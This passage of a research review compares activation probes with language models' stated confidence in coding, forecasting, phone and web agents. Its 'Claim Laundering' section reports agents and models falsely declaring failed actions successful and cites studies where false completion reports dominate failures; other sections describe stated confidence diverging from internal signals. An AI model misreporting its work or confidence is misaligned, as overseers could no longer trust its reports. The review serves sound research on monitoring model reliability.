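On Pro, a probe on the first layer gets nearly three quarters of the best probe's advantage over guessing. Pro mixes several programming languages, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising a language or project in which edits often break things. On Verified, where the tasks are in Python, most of the signal appears only in later layers, which is better evidence that the model computes something relevant. Qwen's probes also lost only 0.04 to 0.05 when moved to the other benchmark, so they can't depend entirely on features of particular projects.

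There is a simpler signal that would survive such a move. Before the agent's first edit, nothing can have broken, so every activation recorded up to that point has the label "no regression". The researchers included these recordings. Let f be their share of all the recordings labelled "no regression". A score that registers only whether the agent has edited anything yet would have an AUROC of

f · 1 + (1 − f) · ½ = (1 + f) / 2,

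because it ranks every regression above the recordings from before the first edit and ties with the rest. It would match Qwen's 0.72 on Verified if f were 0.44, and the 0.79 on Pro if f were 0.58. Such values are plausible, since the median attempt contained only two edits and agents usually read a good deal of code before changing any. The same problem affects the probes for correctness, because the tests that define success fail at the start of every task.

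None of this shows that the probes detect only the first edit. Testing them on recordings made after that edit and comparing attempts at the same task would show how much they detect about the damage itself. The existing data is enough for both checks.

### How far ahead do the predictions reach?

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the properties that the program would have k steps later, with a separate probe for each k up to 50. They call the distance over which this works the latent programming horizon. For Laguna-XS.2, they report these approximate values for whether the program will pass its tests:

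| Steps ahead | AUROC on Verified | AUROC on Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The values fall steeply over the first 25 steps and then level off. The regression results, shown only as curves, also decline with distance. The researchers conclude that the agents represent the outcomes of edits up to roughly 25 steps before making them.

The probe could be predicting later outcomes by reading the current state of the program. The "program 25 steps ahead" is whatever the latest edit has produced by then, and with a median of two edits per attempt, it is often the current program. If an agent edits a file at step 20 and not again until step 45, a probe at step 21 can predict the state at step 41 by reading the current state. A probe with no information about future edits would therefore still beat chance, and its advantage would shrink with distance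 as more edits intervened.

Task difficulty could explain the plateau. Programs for easy tasks are more likely to be correct 50 steps later, and a task's difficulty stays the same as the horizon grows. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probes on the same collection of attempts also suggest this, since over the first ten turns they were hardly better than chance at predicting which attempts at the same task would eventually succeed.

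The values at zero steps are higher here than in the first table, where Laguna scored 0.73 on both benchmarks. The researchers dropped the last 50 steps of each attempt to keep the sample the same at every horizon. Because attempts were limited to 100 steps, this left at most the first half of the long ones. A larger share of the remaining recordings would come from before the first edit, which would raise the AUROC according to the formula above.

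An experiment to test for real foresight would use only cases where an edit between the recording and the predicted step changes the label. For example, it could check whether activations at step 21 help predict that an edit at step 45 will break a test, compared with a forecast based on the task and the current program. An above-chance result would be much stronger evidence of foresight than the present curves.

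### Predicting whether the whole attempt succeeds

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used activations to estimate the probability that a complete attempt had succeeded. It tested three small coding models in three environments: running Bash commands, querying SQL databases and writing Python functions. Each attempt had at most ten turns.

Their first method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how the activations change during an attempt. For two successive recordings h<sub>t</sub> and h<sub>t+1</sub>, it computes the change in direction and the relative size of the change:

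d<sub>cos</sub> = 1 − (h<sub>t</sub> · h<sub>t+1</sub>) / (‖h<sub>t</sub>‖ ‖h<sub>t+1</sub>‖)

d<sub>rel</sub> = ‖h<sub>t+1</sub> − h<sub>t</sub>‖ / (‖h<sub>t</sub>‖ + ε)

The bars denote the length of a vector, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method also divides the distance between the first and last recordings by the total distance travelled:

efficiency = ‖h<sub>T</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>‖ / Σ<sub>t=1…T−1</sub> ‖h<sub>t+1</sub> − h<sub>t</sub>‖.

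If the activations move three units in one direction and then one unit back, they have travelled four units but ended two units from where they started, so the efficiency is 0.5. Logistic regression estimates the probability of success from 28 such measurements.

The second method, the Action Representation Probe, ignores movement. It takes the final-layer activations a<sub>t</sub> at the end of each action, leaves out the command that submits the answer, and averages the rest:

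ā = (1/n) Σ a<sub>t</sub>,

where n is the number of actions. It then compresses this average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. Platt scaling, the rescaling formula described earlier, adjusts the resulting probabilities.

Mammen and colleagues compared both methods with two that use only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. One rescales the average probability. The other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), computes 48 features from how the probabilities change during the attempt. The study did not include verbal confidence as a baseline, so we can't tell from it whether probes do better than asking the agent. Each table cell lists the values for average token probability, HTC, trajectory dynamics and the action probe, in that order.

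| Model and environment | Success rate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 34% | 0.63 / 0.74 / 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.218 / 0.196 / 0.183 / 0.162 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71% | 0.62 / 0.74 / 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.197 / 0.176 / 0.169 / 0.144 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51% | 0.56 / 0.66 / 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.247 / 0.231 / 0.234 / 0.216 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30% | 0.51 / 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.216 / 0.221 / 0.212 / 0.190 |
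| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67% | 0.70 / 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.197 / 0.164 / 0.171 / 0.151 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47% | 0.51 / 0.68 / 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.249 / 0.222 / 0.229 / 0.214 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 23% | 0.48 / 0.70 / 0.73 / 0.65 | 0.175 / 0.165 / 0.162 / 0.167 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50% | 0.45 / 0.73 / 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.251 / 0.211 / 0.239 / 0.187 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 36% | 0.52 / 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.230 / 0.218 / 0.211 / 0.179 |

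The action probe beat HTC on both measures in eight of the nine settings. The exception, DeepSeek in Bash, has only 200 tasks and about 45 successes, so that result may be noise. Trajectory dynamics had a higher AUROC than HTC in only five settings. The content of the activations at each action therefore seems to matter more than how far they move between actions.

The action probe's probabilities were also usable without adjustment, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.02 and 0.07. DeepSeek's average token probability in Bash had a lower ECE, 0.006, but after rescaling it gave nearly the same forecast every time. All four methods learned from outcomes in the same environment, which an agent normally can't do when asked for its confidence.

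These results are about recognising success after the work is done. The action probe averages activations over every action in the attempt, including those computed after the model had read error messages and query results. Mammen and colleagues suggest using it to stop a bad action before it runs, but they did not test predictions from a partial attempt. Each model also made only one attempt per task, so the results can't show whether the probe detects good work or easy tasks.

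In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure during the attempt. Their small agents crafted items from recipes in the game TextCraft or shopped in WebShop. In TextCraft, a linear probe predicted failure after the first round with an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.90 by round 3. A classifier based on the agent's behaviour was barely better than chance in the first round.

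However, that classifier used only token probabilities, text lengths and the number of error messages, not the description of the task. The model's activations do reflect that description, and items with long recipes are harder to craft. TextCraft had 100 tasks with eight attempts at each, so at least 99% of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC compare attempts at different tasks. A baseline that counted the steps in the recipe would help show whether the probe detects early mistakes or just difficult items.

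The probes can save computation in either case. Ruan and colleagues set thresholds for stopping an attempt at each of the first six rounds, aiming to let 90% of successful attempts finish. In the best settings, this saved 60% of generated tokens in TextCraft and 55% in WebShop.

### Do probes beat a classifier that reads the text?

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with a text classifier on long solutions to mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, which had no tools or environment. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. The text classifier used eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

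The probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text classifier. This advantage was smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set beforehand. The probe's AUROC dropped to 0.73 and 0.72 after they removed the influence of five variables, including solution length and problem difficulty. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the activations contained information that the text features did not.

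The study also tested whether probes could find the step at which a solution went wrong. To label this step, the researchers restarted each wrong solution from many points, 8 or 16 times from each point in the main collection, and looked for the point after which at most 10% of the continuations ever succeeded. On held-out solutions by the smaller model, the probes came within two steps of the labeled step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through. Better probes may be possible, because the labels are noisy and the software read the final activations from too early a position for about half the solutions.

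A probe can be well calibrated overall and still miss most failures of a particular kind. Subhnil and colleagues found that, for the larger model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable, compared with 47% of those that could still have been rescued at the end. Wrong solutions made up only about 17% of the total, so these errors had little effect on average calibration. An agent that misreads a file early and builds on the misreading fails in a similar way, and a probe might miss that failure too, though nobody has shown this.

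Simple text classifiers sometimes predict correctness better than probes of a model's activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, using the first 48 tokens of each. A probe picked the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs, and a classifier based on word frequencies did so in 76%. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write out logical conclusions. Ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text.

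Probes did clearly better on phone tasks. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether models could infer from long screen descriptions if an agent's action had really worked. Across all cases, probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, and a text classifier had 0.59. The models' own AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.61 when the record claimed success whether or not the action had worked. This is promising for detecting unnoticed side effects, but the probes needed suitable training data. After training on artificial examples, their AUROC on real phone screens was only 0.63.

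A probe that reads activations before the model starts writing can only pick up differences between tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), such a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Every attempt at the same task has the same prompt and therefore the same activations at that point, so the probe's within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

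### Does the model use or report what a probe can read?

A probe trained on the outcomes of many attempts can find a pattern in an agent's activations that predicts those outcomes, but the agent may not use that pattern. If a probe correctly estimates an 80% chance of a regression and the agent submits its work anyway, the agent may have access to this information and disregard it, or it may have no mechanism that connects those activations to its choice of action.

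To tell these apart, researchers have to intervene on the activations. They can add a multiple of the probe's weights, which raises or lowers the probe's prediction, and see whether the agent then checks its work or edits the code differently. Silva and colleagues leave this to future work. Subhnil and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on reasoning models, in which changing the activations along a probe's direction did not consistently improve accuracy. The experimenters concluded that the signal could be used to diagnose errors but not to correct them.

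Villuri and colleagues give a clear example of information that a model computes but doesn't report. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, including in kinds of argument absent from the probe's training data. Part of this separation came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe on activations computed without the premises still reached 0.82.

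Most of the information was available without a probe. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but it favoured "yes" in every case. Moving the threshold between the two answers, a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores. Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing probes with output probabilities as well as with text. Their questions were short and artificial, and none asked about a later consequence, so a larger gap could remain in agents. (The next section compares probes with what models state when asked for their confidence.)

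## Does stated confidence match what probes find inside the model?

In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, a model answered "yes" every time, although a probe could separate most valid conclusions from invalid ones. Several research groups think that models similarly compute a good estimate of their own reliability but state a different number. Testing this requires checking whether the probe's reading and the stated confidence rise and fall together, whether one is better calibrated, and whether the activations that the probe reads influence the stated confidence.

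A made-up example shows why these questions need separate answers. Two models each answer equal numbers of four types of question, and both are right 20% of the time on the first type, 40% on the second, 60% on the third and 80% on the fourth. A probe on each model gives exactly these probabilities of a correct answer.

| | 20% type | 40% type | 60% type | 80% type | Correlation with the probe | ECE |
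|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A states | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Model B states | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | None | 0 |

Model A's stated confidence correlates perfectly with the probe's output but is far too high, while Model B's is calibrated but unrelated to the probe. Model A's perfect correlation doesn't show that the activations the probe reads influence its stated confidence. The model might base that confidence on the length of the question, which would also correlate with the probe's output if longer questions happen to be harder.

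### Forecasts of real events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares models' stated confidence with probe estimates on questions such as which court would hold a particular hearing. The model reads the question, usually with five news articles, reasons about it, and then gives a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The researchers tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained to forecast, and two general-purpose GLM models. The probes combined activations from many tokens of the prompt and the reasoning.

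| Model | ECE: probe | ECE: stated | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The probes were better calibrated than the stated probabilities on all three models. The Eternis model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. Its forecasts at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

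However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on the outcomes of thousands of similar forecasts, while the researchers scored the stated probabilities without adjustment. This may account for most of the gap for the Eternis model. Its stated probabilities ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, so anyone with the same outcomes could replace a stated 93% with 70% and a stated 75% with 44%, and get much better calibration without reading any activations.

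The same study also tested recalibration on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to state calibrated confidence. After recalibration, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. But the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

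In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the probe also had about the same ECE as recalibrated stated confidence, but it had a better Brier score (0.152 against 0.171) because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. A probe's advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones is therefore stronger evidence that the activations contain extra information than an advantage in raw calibration is.

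Among the forecasting models, probes ranked forecasts better than stated probabilities did only for the two GLM models. The models often drafted an answer or a probability while reasoning. A probe that reads activations from that text could pick up the draft and would then add little to what the model states. To rule this out for GLM-4.7-Flash, the researchers kept only the 423 of 2,960 forecasts that had no drafted answer and a usable stated probability. The probe's AUROC was still 0.055 higher, but the 95% interval (−0.006 to 0.111) included zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed forecasts with a drafted probability, and the probe's advantage on the remaining 1,747 was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149). The probe's better ranking is therefore well supported only for GLM-4.5-Air.

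The probes may mostly detect properties of the question rather than of the particular attempt. On the Eternis model, a probe that read only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as one that also read the reasoning. A prompt-only probe can't rank attempts at the same question, and it could succeed partly by detecting whether the articles contain the answer. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

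Stated confidence also seems to depend mainly on the prompt. The researchers made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, skip its reasoning and answer immediately. Its average confidence on each question hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.90 on the main test set and 0.78 to 0.87 on two others. The immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main set's questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

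This result may not carry over to agents, because a forecaster has all its evidence before it starts to reason, whereas an agent receives new evidence after each tool call. An agent whose confidence stayed fixed from the first prompt would ignore much of what it had found.

The Eternis 8B model's stated probability and the probe's reading differ in calibration but respond to much of the same evidence. When the researchers removed one article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector" because the model's written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of the change. This happened in 107 of the 460 cases where removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points. The stated probability still reflected the removal in those cases, so only the written reasoning was at fault.

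### Thirty models, and a weak correlation

The largest comparison measures internal confidence with token probabilities rather than probes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

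Within a task, the average correlation between stated confidence and the confidence estimated by probes was 0.135, so a linear fit would explain only about 2% of the variation in either. Averages over whole tasks, models and prompts correlated much more strongly, at 0.48. A supervisor judging individual answers needs agreement within tasks, and the higher correlation can easily make that agreement look stronger than it is.

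Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to a lack of variation in the models' stated confidence. Smaller base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often rated nearly every answer 8 or 10. Larger instruction-tuned models often gave their chosen option a probability close to 1. If a model gives every answer the same rating, its ratings can't correlate with anything it computes internally.

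Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation between stated confidence and the probe signal than base models (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191. On one task, which involved humorous edits of names, stated confidence and the probe signal correlated well even though accuracy was low. The researchers suggest that both may have reflected how familiar a name looked.

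### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence measures how ready a model is to commit to its answer. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence before being told about a second step. In that step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

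Kumaran then computed

gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness.

The first term is the chance that an answer the model later sends had a higher confidence rating than one it later withholds. A positive gap means that confidence predicts whether the model sends an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning, giving eight combinations of model and question set. When the models rated their confidence on a scale of ten verbal labels, the gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. The median gap was 0.20 when they gave a number from 0 to 100, and 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of rating. The gap for stated confidence also appeared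 in four reasoning models.

A gap between the AUROCs for commitment and correctness doesn't by itself show that confidence reflects something other than correctness. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on half its answers and 80% on the other half, is right exactly that often, and sends only the answers at 80%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC is 1 for commitment and 0.62 for correctness. The gap is 0.38 because the stated number fully determines whether the model sends an answer, while whether the answer is correct also depends on chance.

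Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is better evidence that stated confidence partly reflects something unrelated to correctness.

The stated confidence could still be a mistaken estimate of correctness, though. If a model wrongly judges an answer to be reliable, and does so again when it sees the answer a second time, the error will raise both its confidence and its chance of sending the answer. The error would then predict whether the model sends the answer but not whether the answer is correct, as Kumaran found. It is therefore hard to tell from this kind of behaviour whether the model is reporting its readiness to commit or estimating correctness poorly.

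Activations give some evidence about what causes a model to send or withhold an answer. In two Gemma models, activations recorded just after the answer predicted whether the model would later send it, before the prompt had mentioned that choice. In Gemma 4, adding a direction associated with stated confidence to the activations changed how often the model withheld its answers. Kumaran concludes that a shared internal state influences both the confidence rating and the decision, not that the rating causes the decision.

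*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies activations at the same point, just after the answer. Those activations explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) summarizes the resulting account, in which the model stores its confidence near the answer and retrieves it when asked.

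### Do accuracy and confidence have separate directions?

Miao and Ungar trained two linear probes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Both worked on new questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine of the angle between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Sets of ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence were also about as far apart as random sets. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed for accurate confidence but fails to use it when stating a number.

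However, perpendicular weights don't guarantee unrelated readings. Suppose the activations consist of two independent numbers, x and y, and the probes read x + y and x − y. Their weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, but the correlation between their readings is

(Var x − Var y) / (Var x + Var y).

Two probes with orthogonal weights can still give correlated readings. For example, if x and y are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the correlation between x + y and x − y is 0.8. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so comparing the two probes' readings on the same questions would test the claim more directly than comparing their weights.

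Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". They found a confidence direction by comparing activations from high- and low-confidence cases, and found an accuracy direction in the same way. The cosine between the two directions was as high as 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem. The name may be misleading, since the second prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. The effect therefore seems to come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from reasoning.

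Their intervention shows more clearly that activations along the confidence direction influence stated confidence. Varying how much of this direction they added to Llama-3.1-8B's activations moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%, compared with 45% when they left the activations alone. But this doesn't show that activations along the accuracy direction also influence stated confidence, which an honest report of the model's chances of being correct would require.

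### Components that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that inflate confidence. Two models with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in a separate step. When a model had been confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with another and traced which components changed the rating. Most of the effect came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers, mainly MLP blocks, which process information at each token, and a few attention heads, which move information between tokens.

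Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered its preference for high confidence numbers over low ones by 8.5 units. The drop was 7.7 units with a different plausible but wrong answer, and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase. The drop was similar whether the new answer was true or false, which suggests that these components respond to whether the answer is the model's own.

The choice of cases weakens this conclusion somewhat. The researchers identified these components using only cases where inserting the correct answer sharply reduced confidence. When they traced cases where the correct answer increased confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. The models may therefore have some components that respond to correctness as well as those that inflate confidence.

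Weakening the components along an overconfidence direction brought confidence closer to accuracy. On one set of questions, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a moderate strength and to 0.020 at a higher one. But the Brier score was better at the moderate strength, 0.146 versus 0.161, so the stronger setting probably made it harder to tell good answers from bad ones. Platt scaling, which changes only the stated number, reduced the ECE to 0.008. We learn more from the intervention about where overconfidence arises than about how best to remove it.

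### When an agent's log contradicts the screen

An agent's own notes can be wrong, which is a difficulty that quiz questions don't have. *Claim Laundering* studies decision models, which choose among fixed options in a single pass and assign each a probability. In one example, an agent taps a phone's Wi-Fi switch and notes that it has turned Wi-Fi on, but the tap failed and the screen still shows Wi-Fi as off. The decision model assigns a 65% probability to stopping and declares the task complete.

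The researchers built sets of matching cases in which they changed only the observation, the log of attempted actions or an explicit claim of success. They tested four models on real phone screens, household tasks in ALFWorld and purchases in WebShop. When an action had failed but was falsely claimed to have succeeded, the models still went ahead in 53% to 100% of cases, declaring the task complete, moving on to the next subgoal or buying the product.

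In all 12 combinations of model and environment, some part of the log influenced the decision more than the observation did. For one model in the phone environment, adding the attempted action to the log multiplied the probability of stopping by about 3, and adding a claim of success multiplied it by about 2.2. Changing the screen to show that the action had really worked multiplied it by only 1.05.

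The researchers constructed these failures, so the percentages don't show how often such errors happen in normal use. But models also produce false records on their own. When a language model summarized 200 failed phone actions, with access to the screens before and after, 39% of its summaries reported success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false reports of completion made up 76% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion.

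Probes detected whether the last action had worked far better than the models' own decision scores did. The AUROCs below cover all the constructed cases, for the three models with accessible activations:

| Environment | Decision score | Probe | Classifier that reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.63–0.69 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

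The probes could get perfect scores without detecting any hidden judgment about success. A failed action in ALFWorld always produces the words "Nothing happens", and the WebShop page shows that the required options are still unselected. A simple text classifier can spot these signs every time. The scores therefore confirm only that the decision models had the information and gave it too little weight.

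The phone result is more informative because the long screen descriptions don't state failures explicitly. Recognizing a failure may require working out what the screen should look like after the action. The probes recognized failures better than the text classifier did, on apps absent from their training data. This suggests that the model's own processing had made the outcome easier to detect, though a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

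A model can doubt that an action worked and still choose to stop, so a decision score is not a statement of confidence. The researchers also asked the models directly whether the last step had worked, which is closer to asking what they believe. On phones, the direct question had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes and the share of failures classified correctly) of 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the probe.

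To see why the log outweighed the screen, the researchers copied activations from one case into its matching case, one layer at a time, and measured how the decision changed. In a 32-layer model on phone tasks, copying layer 24 reproduced 60% of the screen's effect but only 25% of the log's. Copying layer 30 reproduced 62% of the log's effect. The model thus seems to process the screen first, and the log's influence grows in the last layers.

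In tests where the researchers made many actions fail silently, live agents succeeded more often when a probe blocked unsupported commitments. In WebShop, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 13.5%, while blocking at random about as often lowered it to 4.5%. In ALFWorld, it rose from 42.5% to 61.2%, but random blocking raised it to 58.2%, because most of the blocked steps had failed and needed another try. The benefit depended heavily on the probe's training data. A probe trained on the constructed WebShop cases blocked 95% of the live agent's purchases, and the success rate fell to 2.5%.

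### A failure to report, or a better-informed probe?

Many of these researchers interpret the gap as a failure of reporting. The forecasting study calls overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The best evidence for this view comes from signals that need little or no training on outcomes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia questions, while the entropy of the first token's probabilities, which needs no training, reached 0.70. In Kumaran's work, token probabilities also ranked answers better than stated confidence did. In these cases the model's output probabilities already contained the better signal, but its stated confidence did not reflect it.

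The same Gemma study found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 for probes, depending on the layer and token they read. The part of that range above 0.70 is harder to interpret because probes are trained on a record of the model's successes and failures, which the model itself may never have had. For instance, a probe can learn from this record that the model usually fails on questions about obscure novelists, even if the activations represent only the topic.

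Ghosh and colleagues found signs that probes rely partly on a question's wording. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree, and on factual questions they usually began to work in the first few layers. In 9 of 11 such settings, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where it began to work. But probes from later layers usually did better than the classifier, so wording doesn't fully explain their predictions.

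*Claim Laundering* also indicates how much the labels matter. After a decision model was trained on labelled phone cases, its own output detected failures on unseen apps with an AUROC of 0.84 in cases where the logs contained a claim of success, compared with 0.74 for a probe on the original model. Before training, the model may have lacked examples of what failure looks like, as well as a way to express it.

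Labels can also contain patterns that have little to do with how an agent fails. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined monitors meant to identify the step at which an agent's attempt became impossible to rescue. Always choosing the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time, but did little better than chance on failures where replaying the attempt could confirm the decisive step. A probe trained on the original labels could therefore score well by detecting that an attempt is about to end.

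The idea that stated confidence reports something other than correctness is based on results from Kumaran and from Zhao and colleagues. This idea and a failure of reporting could both be true, because a model could compute its chance of being right and still base its stated confidence on how strongly it favors its answer. Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the activations that a correctness probe reads and checking whether stated confidence also changes. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't using that information in its report, even if the probe predicts success well.

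### Few comparisons in agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from single answers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare probes and stated confidence directly in a setting with tools. The researchers used either a probe or Qwen3-4B's stated confidence to decide whether the model could do a task without a tool. At one pair of settings, the probe led to 84.8% accuracy with 0.46 tool calls per task, compared with 82.4% and 0.52 for stated confidence. The difference is modest, and it concerns the choice to use a tool, not a consequence many steps later.

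Studies of longer tasks tend to measure only one of the two signals. Mammen and colleagues used probes, and Li and colleagues used stated confidence.

All five of Li and colleagues' models have open weights, so researchers could replay the saved searches and train probes at the same steps. For a fair test, they would ask the agent to estimate its chance of eventual success, recalibrate its answers on the outcomes used to train the probes, and compare attempts at the same question.

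## Do agents act on the uncertainty they express?

A stated probability is useful only if it changes what someone does. The simplest decision rule compares expected gain with expected loss. Suppose an action brings a gain G if it turns out well and a loss L if it turns out badly, while doing nothing brings 0. If p is the probability that it turns out well, acting is worthwhile when

p · G > (1 − p) · L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

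With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the agent should act only when p is above 90%. An agent that states 92% expects to gain 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20 per action. If it is right only 60% of the time, it actually averages 0.60 − 0.40 × 9 = −3. An agent with accurate probabilities loses just as much if it ignores them:

| Agent | States | Is right | Acts? | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, follows the rule | 92% | 60% | Yes | −3 |
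| Calibrated, ignores the rule | 60% | 60% | Yes | −3 |
| Calibrated, follows the rule | 60% | 60% | No | 0 |

More accurate probability estimates would help the overconfident agent but not the one that ignores the rule. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested were more like the overconfident agent, since their choices were fairly rational given their inflated estimates.

The confidence an agent needs before acting rises quickly with the stakes. If a successful deletion is worth 1 and losing live data is worth −999, deleting is worthwhile only when the agent is more than 99.9% sure that it won't lose live data. It would take thousands of outcomes to show that an agent's stated confidence of 99.9% is accurate, so in such cases it is usually better for the agent to check first.

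### Does confidence influence whether a model answers?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of its chosen option, rescaled to be calibrated, and asked for its verbal confidence in a separate call.
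2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its token probabilities from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant facts. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its rescaled confidence was about 77%.

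But the model did not choose very well which questions to skip. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything and 69.1% when it could choose. About 60% of its original answers to the skipped questions were right. Under the decision rule, skipping just these questions is right only if the penalty for an error is between about 1.5 and 2.2 times the reward for a right answer. With a smaller penalty, the model should have answered everything, and with a larger one, nothing. The prompt specified no penalties and contained only the advice that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

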